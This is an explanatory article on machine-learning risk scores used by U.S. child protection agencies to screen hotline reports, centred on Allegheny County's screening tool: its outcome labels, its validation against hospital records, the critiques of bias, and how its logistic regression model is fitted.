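# Machine-learning risk scores for screening reports of child abuse and neglect

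## From hotline call to investigation, and where a risk score enters

In the United States, state and county child protection agencies take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, usually through a telephone hotline, and decide which to investigate. They receive far more reports than they can investigate. For decades, staff decided using their own judgment or a short checklist. Since 2016, a small number of agencies have added a predictive risk model, which is fitted to records of past reports and estimates how likely a newly reported child is to experience some later event, most often removal from home within two years. Staff see the estimate as a risk score, usually from 1 to 20, and can disagree with it. Supporters argue that the score lets staff draw on years of records that nobody could read in the time available. Critics answer that the records reflect whom agencies chose to watch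 in the past, so using a score based on them will lead investigators back to the same families.

### One report, step by step

Professionals such as teachers, police officers and medical staff, many of whom must report by law, made 70.9 percent of the reports that agencies accepted in the year to September 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), a federal compilation of state data. Federal statisticians use "referral" for the initial call and "report" only for one that an agency accepts. Outside the statistics, people call both reports.

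Procedures for handling reports vary by state. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the process in one large western county. A hotline worker takes the call, writes down what the caller knows and opens a record. A supervisor then sorts it. An emergency, such as an infant locked in a car, goes at once to a caseworker on duty or to the police. A call that alleges no abuse or neglect goes no further. State law lists features that make a report eligible for review by a screening team, such as a child under six in the home, or two earlier reports that agencies closed without investigation in the past year. The supervisor and a colleague decide how to handle ineligible reports, which make up about a quarter of hotline calls.

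The rest go to a screening team of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who screen reports a few times a month alongside their main work. They have an hour for up to four reports. They have the caller's account, the family's earlier reports and how each ended, criminal history, and other court records, but they have not seen the child. They can screen the report out, which ends the matter, or screen it in for an informal assessment or a formal investigation. They also decide whether a caseworker must meet the child within three days or five.

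From that point the decision passes to people who do see the family. An intake caseworker visits, gathers information and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. On the formal track the caseworker must make a finding. Substantiation is the finding that the alleged maltreatment occurred, under the state's own definitions and standard of proof. In most cases it puts the adult on a state registry, which can bar that person from certain jobs. A lack of substantiation doesn't prove that no maltreatment occurred. In Virginia, according to the state's Department of Social Services, "unfounded" means that the facts fell short of a preponderance of the evidence. On the informal track, which federal statisticians call "alternative response", nobody makes a finding. Three quarters of the children in Virginia's accepted reports in 2024 were on that track.

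The agency may then open a case and offer services, such as counselling or supervision, or go to court. Removal means taking the child from home into foster care or another placement, including with relatives. It normally needs a judge's approval but does not need a substantiated finding. The Children's Bureau counted about 105,000 victims and 40,000 "nonvictims" (children without such a finding, including those on the informal track) who entered foster care around the time of a report in 2023.

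A re-report is a new report about a child who has been reported before, and it requires only another call. The federal measure of repeat maltreatment in the Administration for Children and Families' *Outcomes 1 and 2* is narrower. It covers only children whom an agency recorded as victims and then recorded as victims again within 12 months.

### How many reports, and how many findings

Child welfare agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 reports in federal fiscal year 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog analysis of the latest edition (January 16, 2026) of the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series. They screened in 47.1 percent of the reports, or 2,058,720, and identified 532,228 children as victims. The Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a smaller total, 4,087,496, which includes only the reports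 states actually counted. Several jurisdictions, including New York and Pennsylvania, cannot supply complete figures on the reports they screened out, so federal statisticians estimate the missing ones. Dividing screened-in reports by the smaller total would give 50.4 percent, which is too high because that total omits some screened-out reports.

The familiar "one in six" is also right as the share of victims among all children who received any response. In 2024 that share was 15.8 percent, which Child Trends rounds to 16 percent in *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026). Another 13.9 percent were on the alternative track, where no finding was possible, and 11.8 percent were included without any allegation about them, typically because the state looks at every child in the household. Without those two groups, the share of victims is about 21 percent,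 or one in five.

Agencies accepted 57.6 percent of reports in 2017, and the share has fallen every year since. Some states attribute their declines to centralised hotlines and more structured screening. Acceptance rates vary widely between states. Missouri accepted 73.4 percent of reports in 2024 and substantiated maltreatment for only about one child in 21, as calculated in *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026). Most families there went through an assessment without a finding.

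National statistics largely leave out the reports that provide most of the evidence about risk scores, because the best-studied screening model is in Pennsylvania. The state separates Child Protective Services reports from General Protective Services reports, which concern less serious neglect, and sends only the Child Protective Services reports to the federal database. In 2024 it logged 41,070 Child Protective Services reports and 176,496 General Protective Services reports. The model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), scores the General Protective Services reports because those are the ones a county may close without an investigation.

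### Judgment, checklists and models

Before 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, used no assessment tool at its hotline. Screeners had access to years of records and had to review the relevant ones, but did not have time to get through everything, and different screeners reached different decisions. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that nearly half of the reports at the bottom of the risk scale went on to an investigation, while a quarter of those at the top did not. Because the model graded the risk after the fact, these figures show how far the model and the screeners disagreed, not who was right. A screener who closed a "high-risk" report may have had good reason to, based on what the caller said.

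Most agencies that wanted more consistency turned to a points-based checklist. The most common is Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms covering several stages of a case from first response to closure. A worker answers fixed questions about the family, and a formula adds and subtracts points to give a risk level. Thirty-four states and the District of Columbia were using SDM in 2021, according to *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a national survey for the American Civil Liberties Union (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021). Anyone can see how many points each answer added or subtracted. But the form has to be short, some of its questions call for opinion, workers make mistakes filling it in, and jurisdictions typically use the same weights without testing them on local families. Using a form also doesn't guarantee agreement. Project Milk Carton cites a Dutch study in which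 professionals using a similar checklist agreed with one another no better than professionals relying on unaided judgment.

A predictive risk model removes manual data entry and most of the subjective judgment from the process. It uses existing agency data on the child, the parents and others in the household, and weights each item by how it was associated with the chosen outcome in past cases. The western county's model uses 460 items, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's history with child protection. By design, it uses no information from the new allegation.

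The team knows what the caller said and must decide whether it fits the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The score estimates, from history alone, how the child's next two years may go. Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the AFST, and Haim acknowledge that the prediction and the legal test do not fully match. A report can have a high score even if it contains no allegation that the law allows an agency to pursue.

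There is some evidence that models rank families better than checklists do. In a California study that the Allegheny department summarises, researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom a model ranked riskiest with an equally large group whom SDM's family risk assessment ranked riskiest. In the model's group, 74.9 percent went into foster care and 33.0 percent had a substantiated allegation, compared with 50.3 percent and 12.8 percent in SDM's group. But the study's lead author, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, is another of the AFST's developers, and the study did not compare the model with screeners' decisions on calls.

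In Allegheny, the screener generates a risk score only after the screening unit has checked the caller's information against official records, added anyone missing from the household and matched names in the county's data warehouse. The screener and a supervisor weigh the score with everything else, though for the highest and lowest scores the software proposes a default decision that supervisors can override. The investigator never sees the score, so that it does not influence the finding. In the western county, which introduced its model on December 16, 2021, the team's leader sees the score on a dashboard, with a colour from green to red. Managers there told teams to treat it as one more piece of information and otherwise to deliberate as before.

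### Two kinds of mistake, made in two places

Any yes-or-no sorting of children can go wrong in two ways. The table applies to both the score (high or low) and the screening decision (in or out). "The outcome" is the later event that the model's designers chose to stand in for serious maltreatment.

| | The outcome later occurs | The outcome does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **High score, or screened in** | True positive: concern, or a visit, for a child who went on to have the outcome | False positive: concern, or a visit, for a child who did not |
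| **Low score, or screened out** | False negative: a child with the outcome whom the score or the screener passed over | True negative: a low score, or a closed report, for a child who did not have the outcome |

Labels such as "false positive" depend heavily on the outcome used. In the western county after December 2021, teams screened in about 41 percent of children, while fewer than 2 percent of all the children in the sample were removed from home within 720 days. If removal is the outcome, at least 95 of every 100 screened-in children would count as false positives, even if teams had screened in every child who was removed. The label means only that no removal was recorded in that period. Few people would call all of those visits needless, since an investigation can uncover real neglect and lead to help without anyone removing a child.

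It also matters whether the error was in the score or in the screener's decision. Suppose a mother spent her own childhood in the system and has several old reports against her, and the model gives her son a 19. The caller's complaint is about a missed dental appointment, and the screener closes it. If the boy is never removed, the score was a false positive, but it had no effect on the family, who will probably never hear of it. Suppose instead that a family with no records gets a 2, and a teacher describes a burn in the shape of an iron. The screener sends an investigator, who finds abuse serious enough for removal. The score was a false negative, which the screener's decision corrected.

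A wrong risk score harms a family only if the screener follows it and would otherwise have chosen differently, and a correct score helps only under the same condition. Screeners also make many mistakes without a score. Even a careful test of the model on old records therefore doesn't measure the score's effect on families. Measuring that effect requires knowing how many decisions changed because screeners saw the score, and whether those decisions changed for the better. Families can't easily provide this information because, as Samant and colleagues found, agencies do not tell them when or how a score influenced a decision.

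### Who has used such tools

Counts of "child welfare algorithms" usually combine different kinds of tools. Samant and colleagues found predictive tools in use in at least 11 states in September 2021, but that count includes maps of neighbourhood risk and programmes that flag newborns for support. Only three of those states, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania, were using tools that scored hotline reports.

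The mixing matters most for tools that rank open investigations. A mistake by such a tool can bring a family closer scrutiny or direct a reviewer to the wrong case, but it cannot cause a needless investigation, because the family is already under one. New York City's severe-harm score is a tool of this type. The city's child services agency has used it since 2018 and now has six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a critical account. The agency says the algorithms prioritise cases for employees to review. The original model estimates the chance of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 18 months, and the quality assurance unit uses it to choose files to check.

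More recent entries in the tables come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* and from two groups that promote predictive models, the think tank FREOPP and the campaign Safe and Stable Futures.

**Tools for screening hotline reports**

| Agency | Dates and status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | In use since August 2016 | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
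| Douglas County, Colorado | Commissioned 2017, live by January 2020, in use | Samant and colleagues; FREOPP |
| Larimer County, Colorado | In use by September 2021, still in use | Samant and colleagues; FREOPP |
| Arapahoe County, Colorado | In development 2021, in use by 2024 | Samant and colleagues; Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Contract by March 2021, since in use | Samant and colleagues; Safe and Stable Futures |
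| Idaho (statewide) | In use by 2026, also for supervising investigations | FREOPP |
| Oregon (statewide) | In use in 2021; the state withdrew it in 2022 | Samant and colleagues |
| Los Angeles County, California | Pilot with the software firm SAS, ended 2017 | Samant and colleagues |
| Wisconsin | Commissioned 2018, never implemented | Samant and colleagues |

**Tools for ranking open investigations and cases**

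| Agency | Dates and status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | In use since 2018 | Defector |
| Los Angeles County, California | Pilot for supervisors from 2021, now countywide | FREOPP |
| Florida, Maine, Indiana | Eckerd tool, from 2013, 2016 and 2018; in use in 2021 | Samant and colleagues |
| Illinois, Alaska, Louisiana | Eckerd tool, ended 2017, 2018 and 2019 | Samant and colleagues |
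| Ohio, Oklahoma | Eckerd tool, ended by 2021 | Samant and colleagues |

The "Eckerd tool" is Rapid Safety Feedback, an Eckerd Connects product that picks out open cases for priority review. Illinois dropped it because it overwhelmed caseworkers with alerts about children supposedly at risk of death or serious injury and missed several children who did die. Los Angeles ended its screening pilot after the software gave high scores to 3,829 children who turned out not to be at risk of the predicted outcome. That is the number of scoring errors, not the number of families visited because of them.

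Only a handful of agencies had adopted predictive models by the summer of 2026, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The federal Administration for Children and Families is trying to increase adoption with grants of roughly $600,000 each for three-year pilots, due to start on September 30, 2026. The recipients are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some will use the money to triage hotline calls, and others will use it for foster placements or paperwork. Ohio and Oklahoma had each previously abandoned the Eckerd tool.

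## What the model predicts: substantiation, re-reporting, removal or injury

Agencies record calls, findings and court orders, and hospitals record injuries, but no agency records maltreatment itself. Anyone who builds a predictive risk model therefore has to choose one of these events as the outcome label, which stands in for maltreatment. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which includes hotline screening among its examples, uses the term "construct gap" for the difference between the recorded event and what decision-makers care about. If the gap is wide, a model can predict its label accurately and still rank children poorly by the danger they face.

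*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the ideal data for building the AFST as records of a group of reported children whom the agency then left alone, so that researchers could see which of them came to harm over two years. No such group exists. Allegheny County investigated about half of the reported children, and an investigation can change what happens to a child afterwards. The developers had to look for an event that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), called "truly independent of the system and not too rare" to predict. None of the usual candidates fully meets both conditions.

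### Five events that could stand in for maltreatment

Of these outcomes, substantiation comes closest to an official statement that maltreatment happened. *Implementation of SEEK in a Children's Advocacy Center*, a paper on screening families in medical settings, reports that investigators substantiated maltreatment for an estimated 656,000 children in the United States in 2019, and calls the figure an underestimate. The figure for 2024 was lower, but agencies were also accepting a smaller share of reports, so the drop doesn't prove that maltreatment became rarer. A model trained on substantiation would miss children whose reports screeners closed and children on an informal track. It would also reproduce investigators' mistakes, including any cases in which they mistook poverty for neglect.

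Substantiation was not an option as the predicted outcome in Allegheny because most of the county's reports fall under General Protective Services, and Vaithianathan and colleagues noted that these reports have no very meaningful definition of substantiated maltreatment. New Zealand's records did allow it. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes a model trained to predict a substantiated finding for children born there in 2010. The researchers scored children born in 2011, flagged the top tenth and top fifth, and compared rates of injury and death, outcomes that do not depend on an investigator's decision.

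Re-reports are common. Of the children in Allegheny's General Protective Services reports between March 2010 and April 2014, 49 percent had another report within two years. The rate was 53 percent for children who had been screened out and 45 percent for those screened in. Re-reports depend on someone calling, so they miss maltreatment that nobody reports. They include calls by separated parents about each other and repeated calls about a single problem. They also depend on who has a legal duty to call. Pennsylvania widened that duty in late 2014, and the developers found that their re-report model performed less well on reports from 2014, whose two-year follow-up extended past the change. Their removal model showed no similar weakness.

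A child is removed when a caseworker asks for it and, normally, a judge agrees. In the same Allegheny records, 13 percent of screened-in children and 5 percent of screened-out children went into foster care within two years, or 9 percent overall. Removal as a label misses maltreated children who stay at home. When a home became safe because an investigation brought help, the model is trained as if the family had never been dangerous. The label also includes removals that a different caseworker or court would not have sought or ordered.

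Hospital staff record injuries regardless of what the agency thinks of the family. About a quarter of the 64,371 children reported in Allegheny between April 2010 and May 2016 had at least one emergency visit or admission at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh between 2002 and 2015. But most childhood injuries are unrelated to maltreatment. Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert (2012), in *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury*, counted 260,294 admissions of under-fives to English hospitals for a fracture or a head or neck injury, and only 3.2 percent had a code related to maltreatment.

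Restricting the label to those codes undercounts maltreatment because doctors use them sparingly. According to *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a screening model, the codes "notoriously underestimate" maltreatment, so researchers tend to count injuries more broadly. But neglect may leave no injury. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse*, 70 percent of the children had no documented injury before a doctor diagnosed maltreatment. Adding other medical billing records doesn't solve this. In *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a model built only on such records had low to moderate accuracy. It identified most maltreated children but wrongly flagged many others.

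Death is the least ambiguous outcome and by far the rarest. Under a law called Act 33, Pennsylvania reviews cases in which maltreatment kills or nearly kills a child. Between April 2010 and February 2015, Allegheny received reports about 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days later, and screeners had closed 10 of those reports. Twenty-one cases are too few to fit a model with hundreds of variables. A label based on these events would also miss nearly all maltreatment, since few maltreated children come close to dying. The developers kept these cases for checking the finished model.

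### Two models, one number

The first AFST combined two of these labels. The developers reasoned that a screener has two options and that each can go wrong in its own way. Closing a report is a good decision if nobody needs to call again. Sending an investigator is a good decision if the child is in serious trouble. So they estimated two probabilities for every child on a report:

- the probability of a re-report within two years, given that the screener screens the report out
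- the probability of removal within two years, given that the screener screens it in

The re-report model was fitted to children whom screeners had screened out, and the removal model to children they had screened in. The software then turned each probability into a rank from 1 to 20. A child in the top 5% on the removal model got a 20 for removal but might get a 15 for re-report.

The screener saw only the highest of these scores across both models and all the children. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the older of two children scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-report, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. But only the removal score could put a report in the group marked for mandatory investigation. For the low, medium and high groups, the score could come from either model.

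Both models used the same scale, so a score of 15 looked the same from either one. But screened-out children were about four times as likely to be re-reported as screened-in children were to be placed in foster care. The developers' test on past reports shows how the two outcomes differ.

| Group shown to the screener | Share of reports | Removal within two years | Re-report within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
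| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 41.8% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 54.8% |
| Mandatory investigation | 24% | 22.3% | 46.8% |

Removal becomes more common with each higher risk group, but re-reports peak in the second-highest. One reason is that many children were in that group because of their re-report score. Another may be that screeners had already investigated three quarters of the highest (mandatory) group, and investigated children had fewer re-reports.

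Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parents of a seven-year-old have separated and are fighting over custody. The father has called the hotline five times in a year to accuse the mother of neglecting the child, and screeners have closed every report. Neither parent has been in jail, and no child in the family has been in foster care. When he calls a sixth time, the re-report model estimates a 70 percent chance of another call, which ranks the child at 18. The removal model also counts the earlier calls, but judges have rarely removed children from families like this one, so it estimates a 2 percent chance of removal, which ranks the child at 4.

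The first AFST would show the screener an 18 and a "high" label. A model trained only to predict removal would show a 4 from the same records. The father may be telling the truth this time, and neither score can establish whether he is, but the screener might take his report seriously with an 18 and probably would not with a 4. His frequent calls would also raise the first AFST's score, whether or not he had a reason to make them.

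Allegheny County replaced this version in December 2018 with one that predicts removal alone. The county's Department of Human Services gave several reasons. High re-report scores could reflect custody disputes or other situations where people keep calling about the same issue. Black children are most overrepresented at the hotline-call stage, so a model that predicts future calls would tend to overrepresent them too. Screeners found that many high-scoring reports did not look like cases for investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital injury records, the re-report model added nothing to the removal model.

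The hospital comparison is the strongest of these reasons because it tested the label against evidence from outside the agency. The screeners' reaction is weaker evidence, since the county had adopted the tool partly to correct their judgment. Dropping the re-report model removed the only part of the tool fitted to children whom screeners had turned away. The developers fitted the new model to the 45,801 screened-in records out of 82,211, so it contains no direct information about what happens to uninvestigated children. The change also gave up an advantage the county had stressed, that re-reports come from the public and not from the agency.

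Oregon borrowed the idea of two labels and changed the second one. In a 2019 description of its Safety at Screening tool, the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) defined the outcomes as removal within two years if staff assign the report for investigation, and a future report that staff assign for investigation if they don't. Requiring an investigation excludes calls that screeners thought unfounded, so repeated calls in a custody dispute would not count if screeners closed them all. But it also makes the label depend on screeners' decisions, which replaces some of the public's bias with some of the agency's.

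Oregon also showed the two scores separately, each on a scale of 1 to 4, so a screener could see when a family had a low score for removal but a high one for future investigation. The first AFST would have merged these into a single high number. In a test on 144,166 children, 7 percent went into foster care and 28 percent had a later investigation. Foster care placement rose to 55 percent among children with the top removal score, and later investigation rose to 68 percent among those with the top investigation score.

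### Danger, or the agency's response to it

Now that the AFST no longer predicts re-reports, the case for it rests on removal being a reasonable sign of danger, which critics deny. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, the ACLU asks how anyone can judge its accuracy when it predicts future agency actions and may also influence them. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and a child can rarely be taken into care without an investigation. If a removal follows, it counts as a correct prediction and may enter the data for the next version of the model.

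The objection would hold even without a feedback loop. Suppose caseworkers were quicker to remove children from some kinds of family than from others where the danger was the same. A model trained on those removals will give the first group higher scores, and it will appear accurate when tested against later removals. In their 2019 methodology, the developers acknowledge "valid concerns" that such models predict the system's response rather than the underlying risk.

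Critics think this happens mainly through poverty. Poor families depend more on public services, so they appear in more government records and meet more people who must report suspected neglect. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), an advocacy group, uses the writer Virginia Eubanks's phrase "poverty profiling". The removal model in the first AFST gave weight to food stamps, cash assistance and disability income. The developers later dropped benefits data, though their stated reason was that current records no longer matched the older ones. They kept neighbourhood poverty rates and added birth records, which show whether Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery.

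According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the tool's creators can defend using such data because it makes predictions more accurate, while critics answer that this choice embeds values others might contest. Greater accuracy won't settle the disagreement, because if poverty affects removal and also appears in the records, using signs of poverty will improve predictions of removal whether or not the children are in more danger.

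The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that a judge decides on removal and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the child welfare agency. This is a fair but partial answer to the charge that the agency evaluates its own work. A judge can refuse a removal that the agency wants but cannot order one for a family the agency never investigated, so the label still depends on which families the agency investigates.

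Investigators never see the score, so it can affect a removal only by leading to an investigation, which limits the feedback loop. The score also can't have affected the labels in the 2018 model, because the developers used outcomes only up to July 31, 2016, just before the county introduced the tool. Those labels still reflect earlier investigation and removal practices, and any version trained on later outcomes would also be subject to the feedback loop.

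How much an imperfect label matters depends partly on how the prediction is used. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the AFST with Hello Baby, another Allegheny model, which predicts foster care placement by age three and is used to offer families early support. It argues that moderate-quality data is good enough for Hello Baby, but that the AFST needs excellent performance because its mistakes could separate families unjustly or leave a child in danger. It considers the AFST unlikely to meet that standard. This overstates what the AFST does on its own, since the score informs decisions about investigation and affects removal only indirectly. Its mistakes can still do more harm than Hello Baby's.

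### Checking the scores against hospital records

The developers respond to the criticism that the model predicts the agency's decisions rather than maltreatment mainly by showing that high scores are associated with injuries that the agency had no part in recording. They first tested this in 2017 by linking the county's reports to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh and grouping children by the highest removal score they had ever received. Of children with a score of 20, 3.14 percent had a hospital visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1, a 17-fold difference. For self-inflicted injury among children aged 7 to 17, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent, about a 21-fold difference. Rates of accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment, differed by a factor of only 1.4.

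This is the hoped-for pattern, but the test did not account for whether the score or the injury came first. A beating might have sent a child to hospital and led to the report that produced the high score. A second comparison used only scores from the two years before a hospital visit. Children who came in after an assault had a mean score of 15.0, against 12.0 for children who had fallen accidentally. The difference is in the right direction but smaller than the first test might suggest.

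The developers also checked the scores against Act 33 deaths and near-deaths more than 50 days after a report. Each additional point on the 2018 model's score was associated with 0.074 more such events per 1,000 children (confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). This association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far too weak to identify which child will die.

For the 2018 model, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services compared hospital visits after "high-risk" reports with visits after all other reports. A report was high-risk if it had a score above 17 and involved a child aged 16 or younger. The department gave the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a visit (the number of children with a visit divided by the number without) were 73 percent higher after a high-risk report.

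| Reason for the hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer visits serve as a placebo test. Abuse and neglect don't cause childhood cancer, so a link between the score and cancer visits would suggest that the score was picking up something else, such as how often a family uses this hospital. The ratio for all children has a confidence interval of 0.95 to 1.61, which is compatible with no link, and the department concluded that there was no strong correlation. Among children who are not Black, however, the interval is 1.16 to 2.43, so the placebo test fails in that group, and the ratio for cancer is slightly higher than the ratio for abusive injury. Cancer visits are rare and this could be a chance result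 in one subgroup, but it still casts some doubt on the injury results, which looked strongest in the same group.

In the table, the score is also linked less strongly to abusive injury than to injuries in general, for all children and in both groups. If the score identified abuse in particular, its link with abusive injury should be stronger.

*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, JAMA Pediatrics, 2020) is the fuller version of this work. It covers 47,305 children and compares the 5 percent with the highest scores to the half with the lowest. Among the highest scorers, 14.5 in every 100 had a hospital visit for some injury, against 4.9 in the low group. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 for injuries associated with abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 for suicide or self-harm. The study found no association with cancer.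 Here injuries associated with abuse do stand out, with a tenfold difference against threefold for any injury. But the comparison leaves out everyone between the two groups, and the county's high-risk rule covers about a quarter of reports, so the more modest odds ratios are the better guide to what that rule picks out.

The study also found that the score was more sensitive to the risks facing White children, and suggested that the child protection system may be under-protecting them. But if a high score is associated with a smaller increase in injuries for Black children than for White children, it may reflect more of the agency's past treatment of Black families and less actual danger. Hospital records alone can't show which explanation is right.

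In these studies, children with high removal scores have more injuries, and worse ones, in records the agency did not create, which undermines the claim that the score measures only bureaucratic attention. The studies don't show that poverty is irrelevant, because poverty could raise both a child's risk of injury and the family's risk of a removal. The cancer test doesn't address this possibility. A better placebo would be an illness that is common among poor children and unrelated to maltreatment.

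The agency's own actions also complicate the comparison. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, point out that child welfare services would probably step in once they considered a family high-risk, which could confound the results. Effective help would prevent injuries and make the score look less accurate than it is. Contact with an investigator can also lead to medical visits that would not otherwise have happened, which could make the score look more accurate. For that reason, *Better Together?* counted hospital visits only from 30 days after each case entered its trial.

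Injuries also do not account for most removals. In the test data for the 2018 model, about 55 percent of the children with a score of 20 entered foster care within two years. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, 2 percent of the top-scoring children had a hospital visit for an abuse-related injury. The samples differ, but not enough to explain a gap of that size. Many of the removals presumably involved neglect, which can be serious without causing a recorded injury. Hospital data cannot show whether caseworkers and courts judged these cases correctly.

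Allegheny County's descriptions of its score blur the distinction between harm and foster care placement. On one public page, the county's Department of Human Services says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county's analytics site accurately describes the score as predicting foster care placement. A screener or parent who reads only the first description would reasonably think that the county had measured harm.

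*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes changing the label for some reports. The method first estimates how screeners would decide each report. If the answer is almost certain and does not depend on one or two individuals, the screeners' decision becomes the label. Otherwise, the label remains the recorded outcome. A developer could make this change only for reports that screeners would almost always investigate. The model would then learn to flag children who appear to need a visit even if they are never removed from home.

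The paper proves that the mixed label is, on average, at least as close to the real target as the recorded outcome is, if the screeners' judgment is at least as good as that outcome in the cases where it replaces it. Past decisions can't show whether this is true, because screeners who agree with one another may all be wrong. If they share a prejudice strong enough to decide nearly every case of a certain kind, the model will learn that prejudice.

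## Which records the model uses and how they become a score

After choosing removal as the outcome label, the developers of the second AFST had to decide which facts about a family to count and how much weight to give each one. Their choices can be inspected because they published the list of variables and the results of the methods they rejected, and the county later gave the weights to outside auditors.

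### One row for each child on each report

The developers started with the reports that Allegheny County received between April 2010 and July 2014 and made one row of data for every child on every report. A call about two siblings produced two rows, and a child with three reports had three. This produced 82,211 rows covering 46,507 children. The developers used the 45,801 rows for screened-in children to build the model.

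Each row has 451 candidate variables describing the child, the family and the report. Many of these count events in a fixed period, such as the number of reports about the child in the past 90, 365 or 548 days. There are separate variables for the child, the parents, the alleged perpetrator and the other children, but one person can have two roles. A father accused of neglect is both a parent and an alleged perpetrator, so his time in the county jail can count under both roles. When the records lack a piece of information, the software enters a zero, and in many cases another variable marks the information as missing.

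The finished model kept 126 of the 451. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services publishes descriptions of them but not their weights, which it supplies on request. By subject, they fall into these groups:

| Subject | Variables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People on the report, and the time of the call | 29 | Child under one; number of teenage parents; biological father on record; call came in the morning |
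| Earlier child protection contact | 31 | Reports about the child in the past 90 days; cases opened on the parents in the past 548 days; child already in foster care |
| Current allegation | 14 | Truancy; neglect; caregiver's substance abuse; inadequate home |
| Birth record | 20 | Mother married; mother without a high school diploma; Medicaid paid for the delivery |
| County jail | 13 | Share of the past three years a parent spent in jail; alleged perpetrator ever in jail |
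| Juvenile probation | 12 | Months on probation in the past year; parent ever on probation |
| Neighbourhood poverty | 4 | Poverty rate above 30 percent |
| Behavioural health services | 3 | No record of services for the child, the parents or the alleged perpetrator |

The size of a group doesn't show its influence, since one heavily weighted variable can matter more than a dozen light ones.

Race is not on the county's lists of predictors. When Vaithianathan and colleagues built the first AFST, they tested it with and without race. Black children made up 56 percent of the group marked for mandatory investigation when race was included and 51 percent when it was not. Both versions put 49 percent of the children in Act 33 cases (deaths and near-deaths) into that group, so the developers recommended leaving race out. They warned that race would still have an effect through records that correlate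 with it, such as criminal history. *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), a web page by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, includes race among the factors that feed the score, which conflicts with the county's lists. The closest item on those lists is a count, in the first version's re-report model, of people whose race was recorded as "unknown".

### Fitting the weights

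The developers used 70 percent of the screened-in rows (32,224) to fit the model and held back the other 30 percent (13,577) to test it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the child will enter foster care within two years, each *x* is one of the child's variables, and each β is the weight on that variable. The constant β₀ sets the starting level.

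An example model has three variables and invented weights. The constant is −2.4, being under one year old adds 0.5, a foster care placement in the past 180 days adds 1.1, and each report in the past year adds 0.15. A baby with a recent placement and two reports has a total of −0.5, which gives a probability of 38 percent. Without the placement, the total is −1.6 and the probability is 17 percent.

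Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. With 451 variables, some of those weights will fit coincidences in the training data that don't recur in other families. The developers used a version called the LASSO, which adds a penalty for every weight. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\beta_j|$$

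where *n* is the number of rows and *y* is 1 if the child entered foster care and 0 if not. The first part gets smaller as the predictions come closer to what happened. The second part gets larger as the weights grow, and λ sets how steep that penalty is. If a variable doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify its penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero and it drops out. That is how 451 variables became 126.

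The value of λ therefore determines how many variables stay in the model. The developers tested a range of values using ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the training rows into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the check. According to the ACLU, they then chose the largest λ whose AUC was within one standard error of the best result, which gave them the simplest model that did about as well as the best one.

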